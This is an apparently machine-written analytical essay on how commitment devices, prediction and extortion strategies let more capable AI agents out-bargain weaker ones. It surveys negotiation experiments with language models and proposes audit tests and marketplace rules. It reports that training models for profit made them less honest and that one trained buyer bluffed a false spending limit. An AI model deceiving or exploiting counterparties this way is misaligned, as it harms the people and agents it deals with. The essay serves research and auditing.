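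A more capable AI model doesn't necessarily succeed more often. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. It covers agents built on large language models, which can lose track of a task over a long context and react to small changes in the wording of a prompt. If only an instruction in its prompt commits A to refusing anything under 80, B might get around that instruction by rephrasing its offer. A smart contract that rejects low offers works equally well for a strong model and a weak one.

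An auditor should therefore estimate q for the device and the agent together. That means finding out who can override the lock, how often locks of that kind have failed, and whether the other side can check them.

### Predicting what the other side will accept

So far B has been willing to accept almost anything. Suppose instead that B has another offer that A can't see, so that B's reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50. A still gets 0 without a deal, and it can bind itself to a single final offer.

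If A offers x points, B accepts with probability x/50, so A expects (100 − x)·x/50. This rises until x reaches 50, so A does best to offer 50, which B always accepts, and keep the other 50. If A can predict B's reservation value, it offers exactly that amount and keeps the rest. B's reservation value averages 25, so A averages 75.

Prediction doesn't help if A can't commit. A may know that B would accept 10, but B also knows that A would accept 50 rather than get nothing. If they split the points evenly whenever neither side is bound, A's average payoffs are:

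| | A can't predict | A can predict |
|---|---|---|
| **A can't commit** | 50 | 50 |
| **A can commit** | 50 | 75 |

A gains 25 points from having both abilities and nothing from having either one alone, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that A had no advantage.

Even rough predictions can be valuable. If A learns only whether B's reservation value is above or below 25, it offers 50 in the first case and 25 in the second, and averages 62.5. But A has to know how rough its predictions are. Suppose its estimate can be off by up to 5 points in either direction. If A offers 5 points more than its estimate, B always accepts and A averages about 70. If A trusts its estimate and offers exactly that amount, B refuses half the time and A averages only about 36, which is less than it would average without predicting. Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common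 failings of language models, so this mistake is realistic.

An auditor can check whether A's offers follow changes in B's reservation value that A isn't supposed to know about. If they do, the auditor can look for the leak. B's earlier deals or the speed of its replies might reveal its reservation value, and an agent that other people can question might disclose its operator's instructions.

### Computing a better commitment: extortion

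Extra computing power can help in games where the best commitment is NP-hard to find, and in games where nobody has thought to look for a certain kind of commitment. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was a game of the second kind. Researchers had studied it for decades before *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) described how one player could force an unequal division on the other.

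In their version, Alice and Bob get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They play many rounds, and each can respond to what happened in the round before. Call the amount by which a player's payoff exceeds 1 that player's gain. Alice can choose a strategy that makes her average gain a fixed multiple of Bob's, whatever he does:

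Alice's average − 1 = χ × (Bob's average − 1)

The multiple χ is the *extortion factor*. With a factor of 3, one strategy that works is this:

| Previous round | Alice's gain minus 3 × Bob's gain | Probability that Alice cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Alice cooperated, Bob defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Alice defected, Bob cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
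| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Each probability is 1 if Alice cooperated in the previous round, or 0 if she defected, plus the number in the middle column divided by 26. The added amount is the change in Alice's tendency to cooperate from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The middle column must then average zero too, which means that Alice's average gain is three times Bob's.

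Bob can still choose how large both gains are. If he always defects, each player averages 1. The more he cooperates, the better they both do, so his best reply is to cooperate every time, but Alice's gain rises three times as fast as his. When he always cooperates, Alice cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the rest, so she averages about 3.73 and he about 1.91. If both always cooperated, each would average 3.

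Press and Dyson also show that Bob gains nothing from remembering more of the game than Alice. For any strategy with a longer memory, some strategy with a short memory gets the same scores against her. Improving his strategy by trial and error still leaves Bob with a lower score than Alice. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, he made small changes that raised his own score, and always ended up cooperating fully. Alice then averaged 3.94 and Bob 1.59.

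The amount Alice can take is limited because Bob needs some reason to cooperate. As the extortion factor grows, her best possible average approaches 4.33, but Bob's approaches 1, which he can get by always defecting.

These strategies are easy to use, though they were hard to find. Press told the writer William Poundstone that the discovery began when his computer search kept crashing. The program worked only if each player's strategy affected that player's own score, and it crashed where this was false. Dyson worked out the general result within a day. Once they had published it, anyone could play one of these strategies with four probabilities and a random number generator. An agent that gains from computing a better commitment may lose that advantage once others copy the commitment.

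### How people and programs responded

The prediction that Bob will give in assumes that he cares only about his own score and has time to learn. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski tested this prediction on 60 students in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014). Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs without being told that the opponent was a computer. Two programs were extortionate and two were *generous*, meaning that they also tied the two players' scores together but never came out ahead of their partner on average.

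The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, as the theory predicts. But they earned only about €0.19 and €0.21 a round, while the generous programs earned about €0.24. People cooperated 34.2 per cent of the time with the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program refused to cooperate at all. Refusing cost them money, but it cost the stronger extortionate program about 2.6 times as much as it cost the people playing against it.

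Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people had resisted because they thought they were playing a person or because 60 rounds were too few to learn in. They had 256 students play against the stronger extortionate and generous programs, and varied the number of rounds and whether the students knew they faced a computer. Extortion beat generosity only when students both played 500 rounds and knew they faced a computer. In that case, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous one 2.263.

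Even then, the extortionate program averaged slightly less than the 3 points of mutual cooperation and well below the 3.73 that the theory allows, although it reached 3.127 in the last 60 rounds. That late rise is a reason for concern about AI agents, which may play far more than 500 rounds. People may also resent a machine's greed less than a person's.

People sometimes turn to extortion when they are rewarded for earning more than a partner. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds of a game. In one version, one player in each pair could win a €10 bonus by earning 10 per cent more than the partner, and ten of 18 did. Players who behaved like extortioners didn't give way when their partners retaliated, but they earned less from the game itself than the generous players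 in a version without a bonus, so extortion was profitable only because of the bonus. An auditor should therefore find out whether an AI agent's training or its operator's targets reward it for beating its counterparts, or only for its own results.

Extortion also depends on what the target can see. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports on a related game in which one player could profit by cooperating only some of the time, as long as the partner still found it worthwhile to cooperate. When partners saw how often this player had cooperated in the past, 10 of 29 players averaged more than they would have got from mutual cooperation. When players submitted a fixed strategy at the start instead of choosing each round, 17 of 29 did. When partners saw only the player's last action, none did. A partner who sees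 one defection can't tell whether it belongs to a tolerable policy or a worse one. So a public record of an agent's behaviour can make a lopsided policy credible, even though the record might seem to protect the agent's partners.

An auditor can look for extortion in a record of play without seeing either agent's code. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, count how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They then find the extortion factor that best fits those four frequencies and measure how close the fit is. In their tests this recovered factors of 2, 3 and 4 almost exactly. The method needs enough data on all four outcomes. If a partner always cooperates, for example, the auditor can't tell from the record how the player would respond to a defection.

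Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament among 204 strategies. The programs with extortion factors of 2, 3 and 4 outscored their opponents in about 86 per cent of their matches, but ranked 200th to 202nd by total score. They often defected against each other and strategies that didn't give in. If Alice and Bob both use a factor of 3, each player's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero.

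The highest-scoring strategies had been trained to maximise total score. They cooperated with other strong strategies and extorted some of the weak ones. A capable agent may therefore look thoroughly cooperative if an auditor tests it only against its equals.

### Checking commitments and avoiding exposure to them

Being able to check the other side's commitments seems clearly useful. Suppose A always announces that it will refuse anything under 80, but is actually committed only half the time. If B can't tell when A is committed, it does best to hold out for 50, and gets 25 on average. If B can tell, it gives in only when A is committed, and gets 35 on average.

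That assumes A behaves the same way in both cases. If A knows that B can check, it does best to lock every time, and B gets 20. If A knows that B can't check and will hold out, locking would leave A with nothing, so A doesn't lock and they split the points evenly. B therefore gets 30 fewer points when it is known to be good at checking. With promises, being able to check helps B. In the earlier escrow example, B did the work and gained 40 points only because it could verify that the money was there.

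An auditor should therefore ask which kinds of commitment an agent can verify and whether it can refuse to verify them. DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether one agent can force another to verify its commitments. If agent A can force agent B to do so, B can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant of A's commitments. DiGiovanni also defines a commitment's credibility relative to the agents it has to convince. A commitment that one counterparty can verify may therefore not be credible to another, which a test with a single counterparty won't show.

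The last channel is avoiding exposure. Blocking incoming messages is risky when both agents do it, but much safer when only one can. Suppose A blocks messages and locks in a demand for 80, while B can't avoid seeing what A has done. B knows that locking in its own demand wouldn't change A's, so it accepts 20. An auditor should find out who controls message delivery, and whether only one side can delay messages, filter them, or prove that it hasn't read them.

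### When the more capable agent does no better, or worse

In every case where A gained, B could see A's commitment or learn it from experience, and B's best reply was to concede. If B can't see the commitment, or has the same commitment device and uses it first, A's greater capability helps it little. It can even hurt A if B knows that A will respond sensibly to whatever B does.

Suppose B is a one-line program that rejects any offer under 80 of the 100 points, and A is the best negotiator ever built. A reads the program, sees that it won't accept less, and takes 20 points. A less capable agent might have misread the program and held out, leaving both with nothing. B's designer can safely deploy the program if they know A won't make that mistake, but it isn't worth deploying if they expect A to hold out for 50 regardless. This is why *The Commitment Races problem* calls agents that choose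 purely by consequences "cowards" as well as "bullies".

Extortion works in the same way, because Alice relies on Bob to find his best reply. Press and Dyson point out that if Bob realises Alice can change her strategy, he can refuse to cooperate in the hope that she will settle for less. She then has to decide whether to give way. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", she is in a stronger position because his refusal can't change what she does.

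The people in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment couldn't change the programs they faced, so each refusal to cooperate only lost them money. But anyone choosing a program to deploy against people like them would have picked a generous one, because generous programs earned more. People also did better against generous programs. Excluding the €10 everyone got for turning up, they earned an average of €7.65 against the stronger extortionate program and €16.78 against the more generous of the two generous programs. A reputation for refusing bad deals can therefore protect a group of agents even when each refusal is a loss, but only if whoever sets the demands learns from the results.

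A fixed rule can be enough to discourage extortion. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the long run it gets the same average score as its opponent, and if Alice uses an extortion factor of 3, the only equal scores she allows are 1 and 1. Bob gets 1 when he could have had 1.91, but Alice gets 1 instead of 3.73 and would do better to cooperate. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence against extortion when the players move one after the other. Bob's designer needs very little computing power to write a tit-for-tat program.

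Simple agents' commitments are also easier to believe. If A is a large neural network and B is a short program, A can read B's code and see that its commitments are real, but B can't make sense of A's network. Suppose that A's lock always holds, but B believes it only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise holds out for 50. A then expects 24 points from locking in 80, compared with 50 without a lock. Locking is worthwhile for A only if B believes it more than 62.5 per cent of the time. If B's locks succeed with probability 0.9 and A's with probability 0.3, the earlier result is reversed, and the less capable agent gets 77 points.

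A can get around this by putting its commitment into a smart contract that B can read. But B can usually deploy the same contract, which binds B just as firmly. If agents believe only simple, readable commitment devices, A's remaining advantages are choosing what to demand and deploying its contract first.

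## Measuring the advantage between AI agents

Researchers have recently had AI models of unequal capability bargain with each other, and the more capable one often does better. But almost none of these experiments let an agent bind itself to a demand and prove to the other side that it has done so. They mainly measure bargaining skill, so any conclusions about commitment drawn from them are inferences.

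### A market run by stronger and weaker agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told the company's model Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how their agents should negotiate. Each had $100 to spend. Claude agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without consulting the employees. The employees later carried out the deals from one of the markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

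Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same people. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, owning better things can't explain why Opus users did better.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. Their items were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

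Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimate for the same item, probably because the two averages cover different items. Even the same-item estimates may be too high, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, and Opus agents may have been better at finding good deals.

People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, so an auditor can't count on them to complain. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

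Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to whether items sold, what they sold for or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for almost all of the difference. This fits the theory, in which the other side has no reason to concede to toughness it can't verify, but a pilot this small could have missed a real effect.

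The participants were volunteers from one company who mostly traded cheap things with their colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. Both models came from the same developer. A better agent got better prices in this market, but the size of the advantage may not carry over to other markets.

### Larger totals and larger shares

A stronger agent might gain by increasing the total value of a deal, by taking a larger share of it, or both. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) found both effects in over 5,000 games with more than 30 models. The agents divided items, bargained over treaties, or decided together how to spend a shared budget. One measure of capability was a model's LMArena score, which is based on people's choices between two chatbots' answers. As capability rose, the agents wasted less of the available gain,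 and stronger agents took more from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models.

The weaker agent can therefore end up with less even when the combined payoff grows. For example, if two equal agents waste 20 of 100 points and split the rest evenly, each gets 40. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, cuts the waste to 5 points and takes 60, the weaker agent gets 35.

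*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that more capability didn't always help when competition was high, and that giving a model more room to reason before answering didn't reliably improve its results. Treaty bargaining results were steadier across differences in capability than results in the other two games.

Despite that last result, treaty talks may not protect the weaker side. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), compares what each agent got with a fair baseline, such as the Nash bargaining solution. It found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating diplomatic treaties. Both findings could be true if exploitation in treaty talks is high but changes little as the capability gap widens. In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two agents, the stronger agents' advantage could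 persist, and it sometimes grew as agents formed coalitions or settled on focal points.

### When models come from different developers

Capability rank predicts bargaining advantage less reliably when the models come from different developers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. If they didn't agree within ten rounds, both got nothing.

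When the three developers' flagship models negotiated with each other, they took these shares of the gain:

| | As buyer | As seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-3-Pro (Google)** | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| **GPT-5.2 (OpenAI)** | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| **Qwen3-Max (Alibaba)** | 60% | 27% | 44% |

The last column and Qwen's share as a buyer are calculated from Liang and Xu's other figures. Gemini did best overall. Qwen did worst because it did so badly as a seller, although it was a better buyer than GPT-5.2.

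In bargaining between two OpenAI models, the more capable GPT-5.2 got 65 per cent of the gain when selling to GPT-5-mini and 52 per cent when buying from it. Averaged over both roles, its share was about 9 points above an even split, but an auditor who tested only one role would have measured a lead of 15 points (as seller) or 2 (as buyer).

Liang and Xu conclude that knowing a model's developer is a more reliable way to predict who captures the gain than knowing the model's capability. Their evidence is indirect, because they never matched a weaker model from one developer against a stronger model from another.

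Patience had the largest influence on the division. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side lost with every round of delay. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67 per cent when it was much more patient than the seller and about 26 per cent when it was much less patient.

In the main set of negotiations, the experiment's design explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in how the two sides divided what they were bargaining over. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained variation, and capability for only 8 per cent. Each model faced a copy of itself in these negotiations, so neither side could gain an advantage from being more capable.

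An owner can also tell an agent to act more patient than the owner is. When the actual cost of each round of delay was 30 per cent, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their prompt gave the cost as 10 per cent. This is close to Leskelä's idea of bargaining through a delegate with different aims. But the other agent knew about the stated patience only because the experimenters disclosed it, whereas in a real deal the owner would have to prove it.

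Extra reasoning effort helped GPT-5.2 reach agreement sooner but didn't change how it divided the gain. Weaker models, however, made plain mistakes. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the three developers' least capable models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, despite instructions to reject them, while the flagship models never did. When flagships from different developers negotiated, they agreed to such contracts in three of 1,440 cases, always with Qwen3-Max as the seller. An auditor should count these deals separately, because checking the arithmetic would prevent them.

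Other experiments find that models have distinct bargaining styles. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models buy and sell an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a weak buyer. In separate games between copies of the same model, final prices closely followed the opening offer, with correlations of 0.91 for Gemini and 0.78 for Claude. A fair comparison therefore has to vary which model makes the opening offer.

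In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models played 38 games. A model's developer was a better predictor of how cooperative it was than its size or reasoning ability. But a model's cooperativeness didn't predict how much it demanded in bargaining, so an auditor can't infer one from the other. Cooperation also changed greatly between versions, so an audit of one version may reveal little about the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano.

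### Training an agent to take more

A smaller model can bargain better than larger ones if its developers train it to. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model as a buyer, rewarding it for the share of the available gain it won and penalising it for exceeding its budget. Against a standard seller, it averaged 77 per cent of the available gain, counting failed deals as zero, up from close to zero before training. GPT-5.4 averaged 40 per cent against the same seller.

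This advantage came with more failed deals. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal 75 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. Roughly, if each possible deal is worth 100 points, the trained buyer averages 41 points and the seller 34, and 25 are lost to failed deals. With GPT-5.4 as the buyer, the buyer averages 18 and the seller 73, and 9 are lost. The trained buyer therefore gets 23 points more than GPT-5.4 does in the same role, and the seller gets 39 fewer.

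One of the trained buyer's tactics was simply to announce a limit. It had $56 to spend on a beauty product, offered $30, said it could "go no higher", and got the product at that price. The buyer could still have offered more, but the seller didn't know its budget and so couldn't tell whether the limit was real.

Liu and colleagues also tested buyers against sellers whose prompts told them to refuse nearly all offers, much like the stubborn types in Abreu and Gul's model. The trained buyer's average fell to 12 per cent of the gain and GPT-5.4's to about zero. Buyers also score badly when talks fail, so these results don't show that stubbornness paid off for the sellers.

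Scores from separate groups don't show which kind of player would take more from the others if they bargained together. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people, language models and simple programs each played only against their own kind, in groups of three that traded coloured chips they valued differently. Programs that estimated the other players' values from their replies achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gain. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59 per cent and GPT-4o 62 per cent.

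### Profit and honesty

Training for profit can also make an agent less honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents trade groceries. In each of several rounds, the buyer and seller exchanged messages and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

They then used two methods to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. The trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45 per cent of the available gain, and the trained seller by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the method. When the seller was trained with the more effective method, the average price was higher than the item's value to the untrained buyer, so the buyer lost money on average.

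Another language model scored the agents' honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4. The trained buyer's score fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72, although the reward included no term for deception. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14 per cent of the gain available.

This shows that training for profit can increase dishonesty, but not that it always does. The experiment trained one small model without step-by-step reasoning. The agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they had no reputation to lose. If agents met repeatedly, dishonesty should make their unsupported claims less persuasive, and a commitment device that the other side could check would become more valuable.

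Knowing more about the other side didn't help these agents much. Before any training, five models from three developers played games in which only one side knew both reservation values. In theory, the informed side should take most of the gain. But when the seller was informed, the buyer got 58 to 70 per cent of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side made extreme opening demands and the informed side conceded towards them.

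*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise found that models often work out early and accurately what the other side wants but don't reliably use this to get better terms. One possible explanation is that they couldn't commit to a final offer. In the earlier example where B had a hidden outside offer, A gained nothing from predicting B's reservation value unless it could make such a commitment. But the language models may simply be failing to use what they know, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

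### Teaching the other side to give in

An agent can also gain by influencing how its opponent learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. Most learning agents treat the other side's behaviour as fixed and adjust to it. A shaper chooses its actions partly to influence what the other side learns from them. Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies work similarly on an opponent that improves by trial and error.

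Researchers first developed opponent shaping for simpler learning programs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes itself as the first exploration of the idea with language-model agents. It introduces ShapeLLM, a method that turns one of two learning agents into a shaper, and finds that language-model agents can influence each other's learning just by interacting.

Shaping how another agent learns could partly substitute for a commitment device. In an invented example, A and B repeatedly divide 100 points. B insists on 50 until A has refused 20 times, then learns to accept 20. A forgoes 1,000 points by refusing, but then gets 80 points a round instead of 50, so it has a net gain after 34 more rounds. A can do this without binding itself in advance, because refusing earns it more points over the whole series, provided that B learns before A gives up.

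An auditor should therefore find out which agents keep learning after deployment. If B keeps learning and A doesn't, B may adapt to A's demands even if nobody designed A to shape B's learning.

### Whether any of these agents could bind themselves

None of the experiments in this table let an agent choose a demand, lock it in and prove to the other side that it had done so, though some came closer than others.

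| Study | Nearest thing to a commitment | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Owners set minimum prices and couldn't intervene later | Other agents had no proof of the minimum |
| Liang and Xu | Each agent knew the other's stated patience | Neither agent could rule out a concession |
| Liu and colleagues | Some sellers had orders to refuse nearly everything | Buyers couldn't check those orders |
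| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | A trade was final once the prices crossed | Either side could change its price in the next round |
| Ríos and colleagues | A limit on turns made the last offer final | The agents couldn't choose to make an earlier offer final |
| Affonso | Some opponents were programs with fixed rules | The models couldn't fix their own rules |
| Qian and colleagues | An accepted trade was final | Nobody could commit to refusing a trade |
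| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | A shaper could influence what the other side learned | The influence came from interaction alone |

The abstract by Zhang and colleagues doesn't mention a commitment device, and nor do the conclusions of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*.

A model that bargains well may also use a commitment device well, but a weaker model could gain more from one. If the weaker model's main fault is that it gives in too easily, a program that refuses low offers on its behalf would correct that fault. A strong model that already holds firm would gain less from the same program.

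The closest published experiment is *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), in which contracts mainly helped the player in the weaker position on unequal boards. But that player wasn't necessarily a less capable model.

### A test that separates the device from the skill

The missing test would vary both how capable the agents are and which of them can commit. It would use a strong and a weak model from the same developer, so that differences between developers don't affect the result. The models would divide 100 points, get nothing without a deal, and be instructed to care only about their own points.

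The commitment device is a short program that runs outside both models. Its user chooses a minimum, and the program then rejects every offer below it. The user can't change the minimum, and the other agent receives proof of it before replying.

1. Run the negotiation with the device available to neither model, only the strong one, only the weak one, and both.
2. In each case, let the strong model make the opening offer half the time. If the agents are buyers and sellers, swap those roles too.
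3. Record each model's average points, counting failed deals as zero, as well as the share of talks that fail and the total points won.

The results might look like this. (All the numbers in this test are invented.)

| Who has the device | Strong model | Weak model | Total | Failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 54 | 42 | 96 | 4% |
| **Only the strong model** | 74 | 16 | 90 | 10% |
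| **Only the weak model** | 38 | 50 | 88 | 12% |
| **Both** | 56 | 24 | 80 | 20% |

Without the device, the strong model leads by 12 points, which is the effect of bargaining skill. The device adds 20 points to the strong model's score when only that model has it, and 8 to the weak model's score when only the weak model has it. In this example, then, the strong model gains 12 points more from the device. If both models had gained 14, the device would have been valuable, but no more valuable to the more capable model.

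An auditor who looked only at shares would overestimate how much the strong model gained, as the last row shows. When both models have the device, the strong model's share of the points won rises from 56 to 70 per cent, but it wins only 2 more points than when neither has the device. The weak model wins 18 fewer. It loses about 7 of those points because more deals fail, and the other 11 because it gets a smaller share of the points won.

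These results still don't explain why the strong model gains more. It might choose better demands, or it might just have an easier opponent, since it faces the weak model while the weak model faces the strong one. To find out, each model also has to play a copy of itself, with only one copy having the device. Suppose the device then adds these amounts to the score of the model that has it:

| | Against the strong model | Against the weak model |
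|---|---|---|
| **Strong model has the device** | +18 | +20 |
| **Weak model has the device** | +8 | +10 |

Against either opponent, the strong model gains 10 points more from the device than the weak model does. Facing the weak model instead of the strong one adds 2 points to either model's gain. So 10 of the 12 points come from using the device better and 2 from having an easier opponent.

The test also needs a version in which a model can announce a minimum but can't lock it in. The announcement should be worded as it is with the real device, but without the proof. Suppose the strong model averages 60 points when it can only make an announcement. Then 6 of the 20 points it gained with the device come from the announcement and 14 from being bound by it. Without this check, an auditor might credit the device with gains that a persuasive bluff, like the one from Liu and colleagues' buyer,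 could have achieved.

Each average would need several hundred negotiations. Suppose individual scores typically vary by about 30 points around their average. If each average comes from 100 negotiations, and each model has its own separate games without the device, the margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 12 points either way. With 400 negotiations for each average, it is about 6 points.

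The experimenters should also record how often each model tries to commit, how often the lock holds and how often the other side believes it. From these records they could calculate each model's commitment success rate, q, and compare it with the thresholds worked out earlier. They should repeat the test with models from different developers and whenever a developer releases a new version.

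## Limiting the advantage through the rules of the setting

If a more capable agent gains more from a commitment device, whoever controls the setting can limit its use. A marketplace, a regulator and a treaty body have different powers, but each can make rules about who may commit, to what, when, and with what right to withdraw.

| | Who may commit | To what | When | Right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
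| **Marketplace** | Agents with a verified owner | Demands up to a maximum | By a shared deadline | The marketplace cancels locks that clash |
| **Regulator** | Agents whose owner is liable for harm | Anything except certain threats | After a person has approved | A person can always override |
| **Treaty body** | States that accept inspection | The same limits for every member | Once the other members have joined | Only at the end of a fixed term |

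Reid and colleagues point out that the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share. A company that owns every agent can change any of them. Members of a marketplace follow agreed rules, but none of them controls the whole system, and the open internet has no central authority. An agent can therefore escape a marketplace's rules by binding itself with a smart contract elsewhere and showing that contract to the other side. Preventing this requires power over the agent's owner.

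### Equal access to strong agents

The simplest remedy is to give both sides equally good agents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, this would have removed the price advantage that people with the stronger model had. But when agents can bind themselves, two equally good agents can waste much of what they are dividing.

In the earlier case, A's attempts to lock in 80 points succeed with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.3. A tries, B holds back, and they expect 77 and 23 points. (The numbers for A and B are again illustrative.) If a marketplace gives B a commitment device as reliable as A's, each agent expects 32 points in the symmetric equilibrium found earlier, and 36 per cent of talks end in conflict. Their expected total falls from 100 points to 64, with B gaining 9 and A losing 45.

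The marketplace could make A's device less reliable instead.

| A's success rate | B's success rate | A expects | B expects | Total | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 77 | 23 | 100 | 0% |
| **0.9** | **0.9** | **32** | **32** | **64** | **36%** |
| 0.61 | 0.3 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 48.5 | 36.5 | 85 | 15% |
| **0.3** | **0.3** | **45.5** | **45.5** | **91** | **9%** |
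| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0% |

Lowering A's success rate to 0.61 helps B almost as much as raising B's to 0.9, and nothing is lost to conflict because B still does best to hold back. If A's rate drops below 0.6, B starts trying to commit too, and conflict jumps to 18 per cent, then falls as A's device gets worse. A marketplace that mainly wants to avoid conflict could stop at 0.61, while one that wants equality should weaken both devices as far as it can. Raising B's success rate has no effect until it passes 0.6, because until then A keeps trying and B keeps holding back.

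These figures assume that the only demand an agent can lock in is 80, that the agents choose simultaneously, and that they split the points evenly if neither lock holds. They also assume that the locks fail independently. If two locks with a success rate of 0.9 always held or failed together, each agent would expect 33.8 points and conflict would occur 32 per cent of the time.

The conflict at 0.9 also depends on the agents having no way to decide which of them should hold back. A public coin toss would solve this. The loser would hold back, because it expects 23 points from doing so and 9.5 from trying anyway. Each agent would then average 50 points, with no conflict. When both success rates are 0.3, the loser would do better to try anyway, so the marketplace would have to give a device only to the winner.

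Equal access is easy to evade, because an owner can bring a better private agent and use the marketplace's agent only to pass on messages. Even agents with the same powers may not use them equally well. One part of *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had four models choose an investment and then name a final price to a selling program that would accept $500. The two frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, made the best choices every time. Of the two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna gave up $88,900 of an available $137,000 on average, mostly by offering far more than it needed to, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up $31,800. When the instructions explained how the program would respond, Luna's loss fell to $37,200 and Haiku's to $5,100. A marketplace that gives weaker agents a commitment device should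 therefore also explain how the other side is likely to react to it.

### Limits on demands and threats

A marketplace can also limit how much an agent may lock in. Suppose both success rates are 0.9, but neither agent can lock in a demand above 60. An agent that gives way then gets 40 points instead of 20, so it has less reason to risk a clash. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent tries to commit 22 per cent of the time and expects 48 points, and the chance of conflict falls to 4 per cent.

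This works when everyone knows the total is 100. In a real sale, the marketplace may not know what the item is worth to either side. A seller that overstates its costs can then make a demand for most of the gain look like a demand for half.

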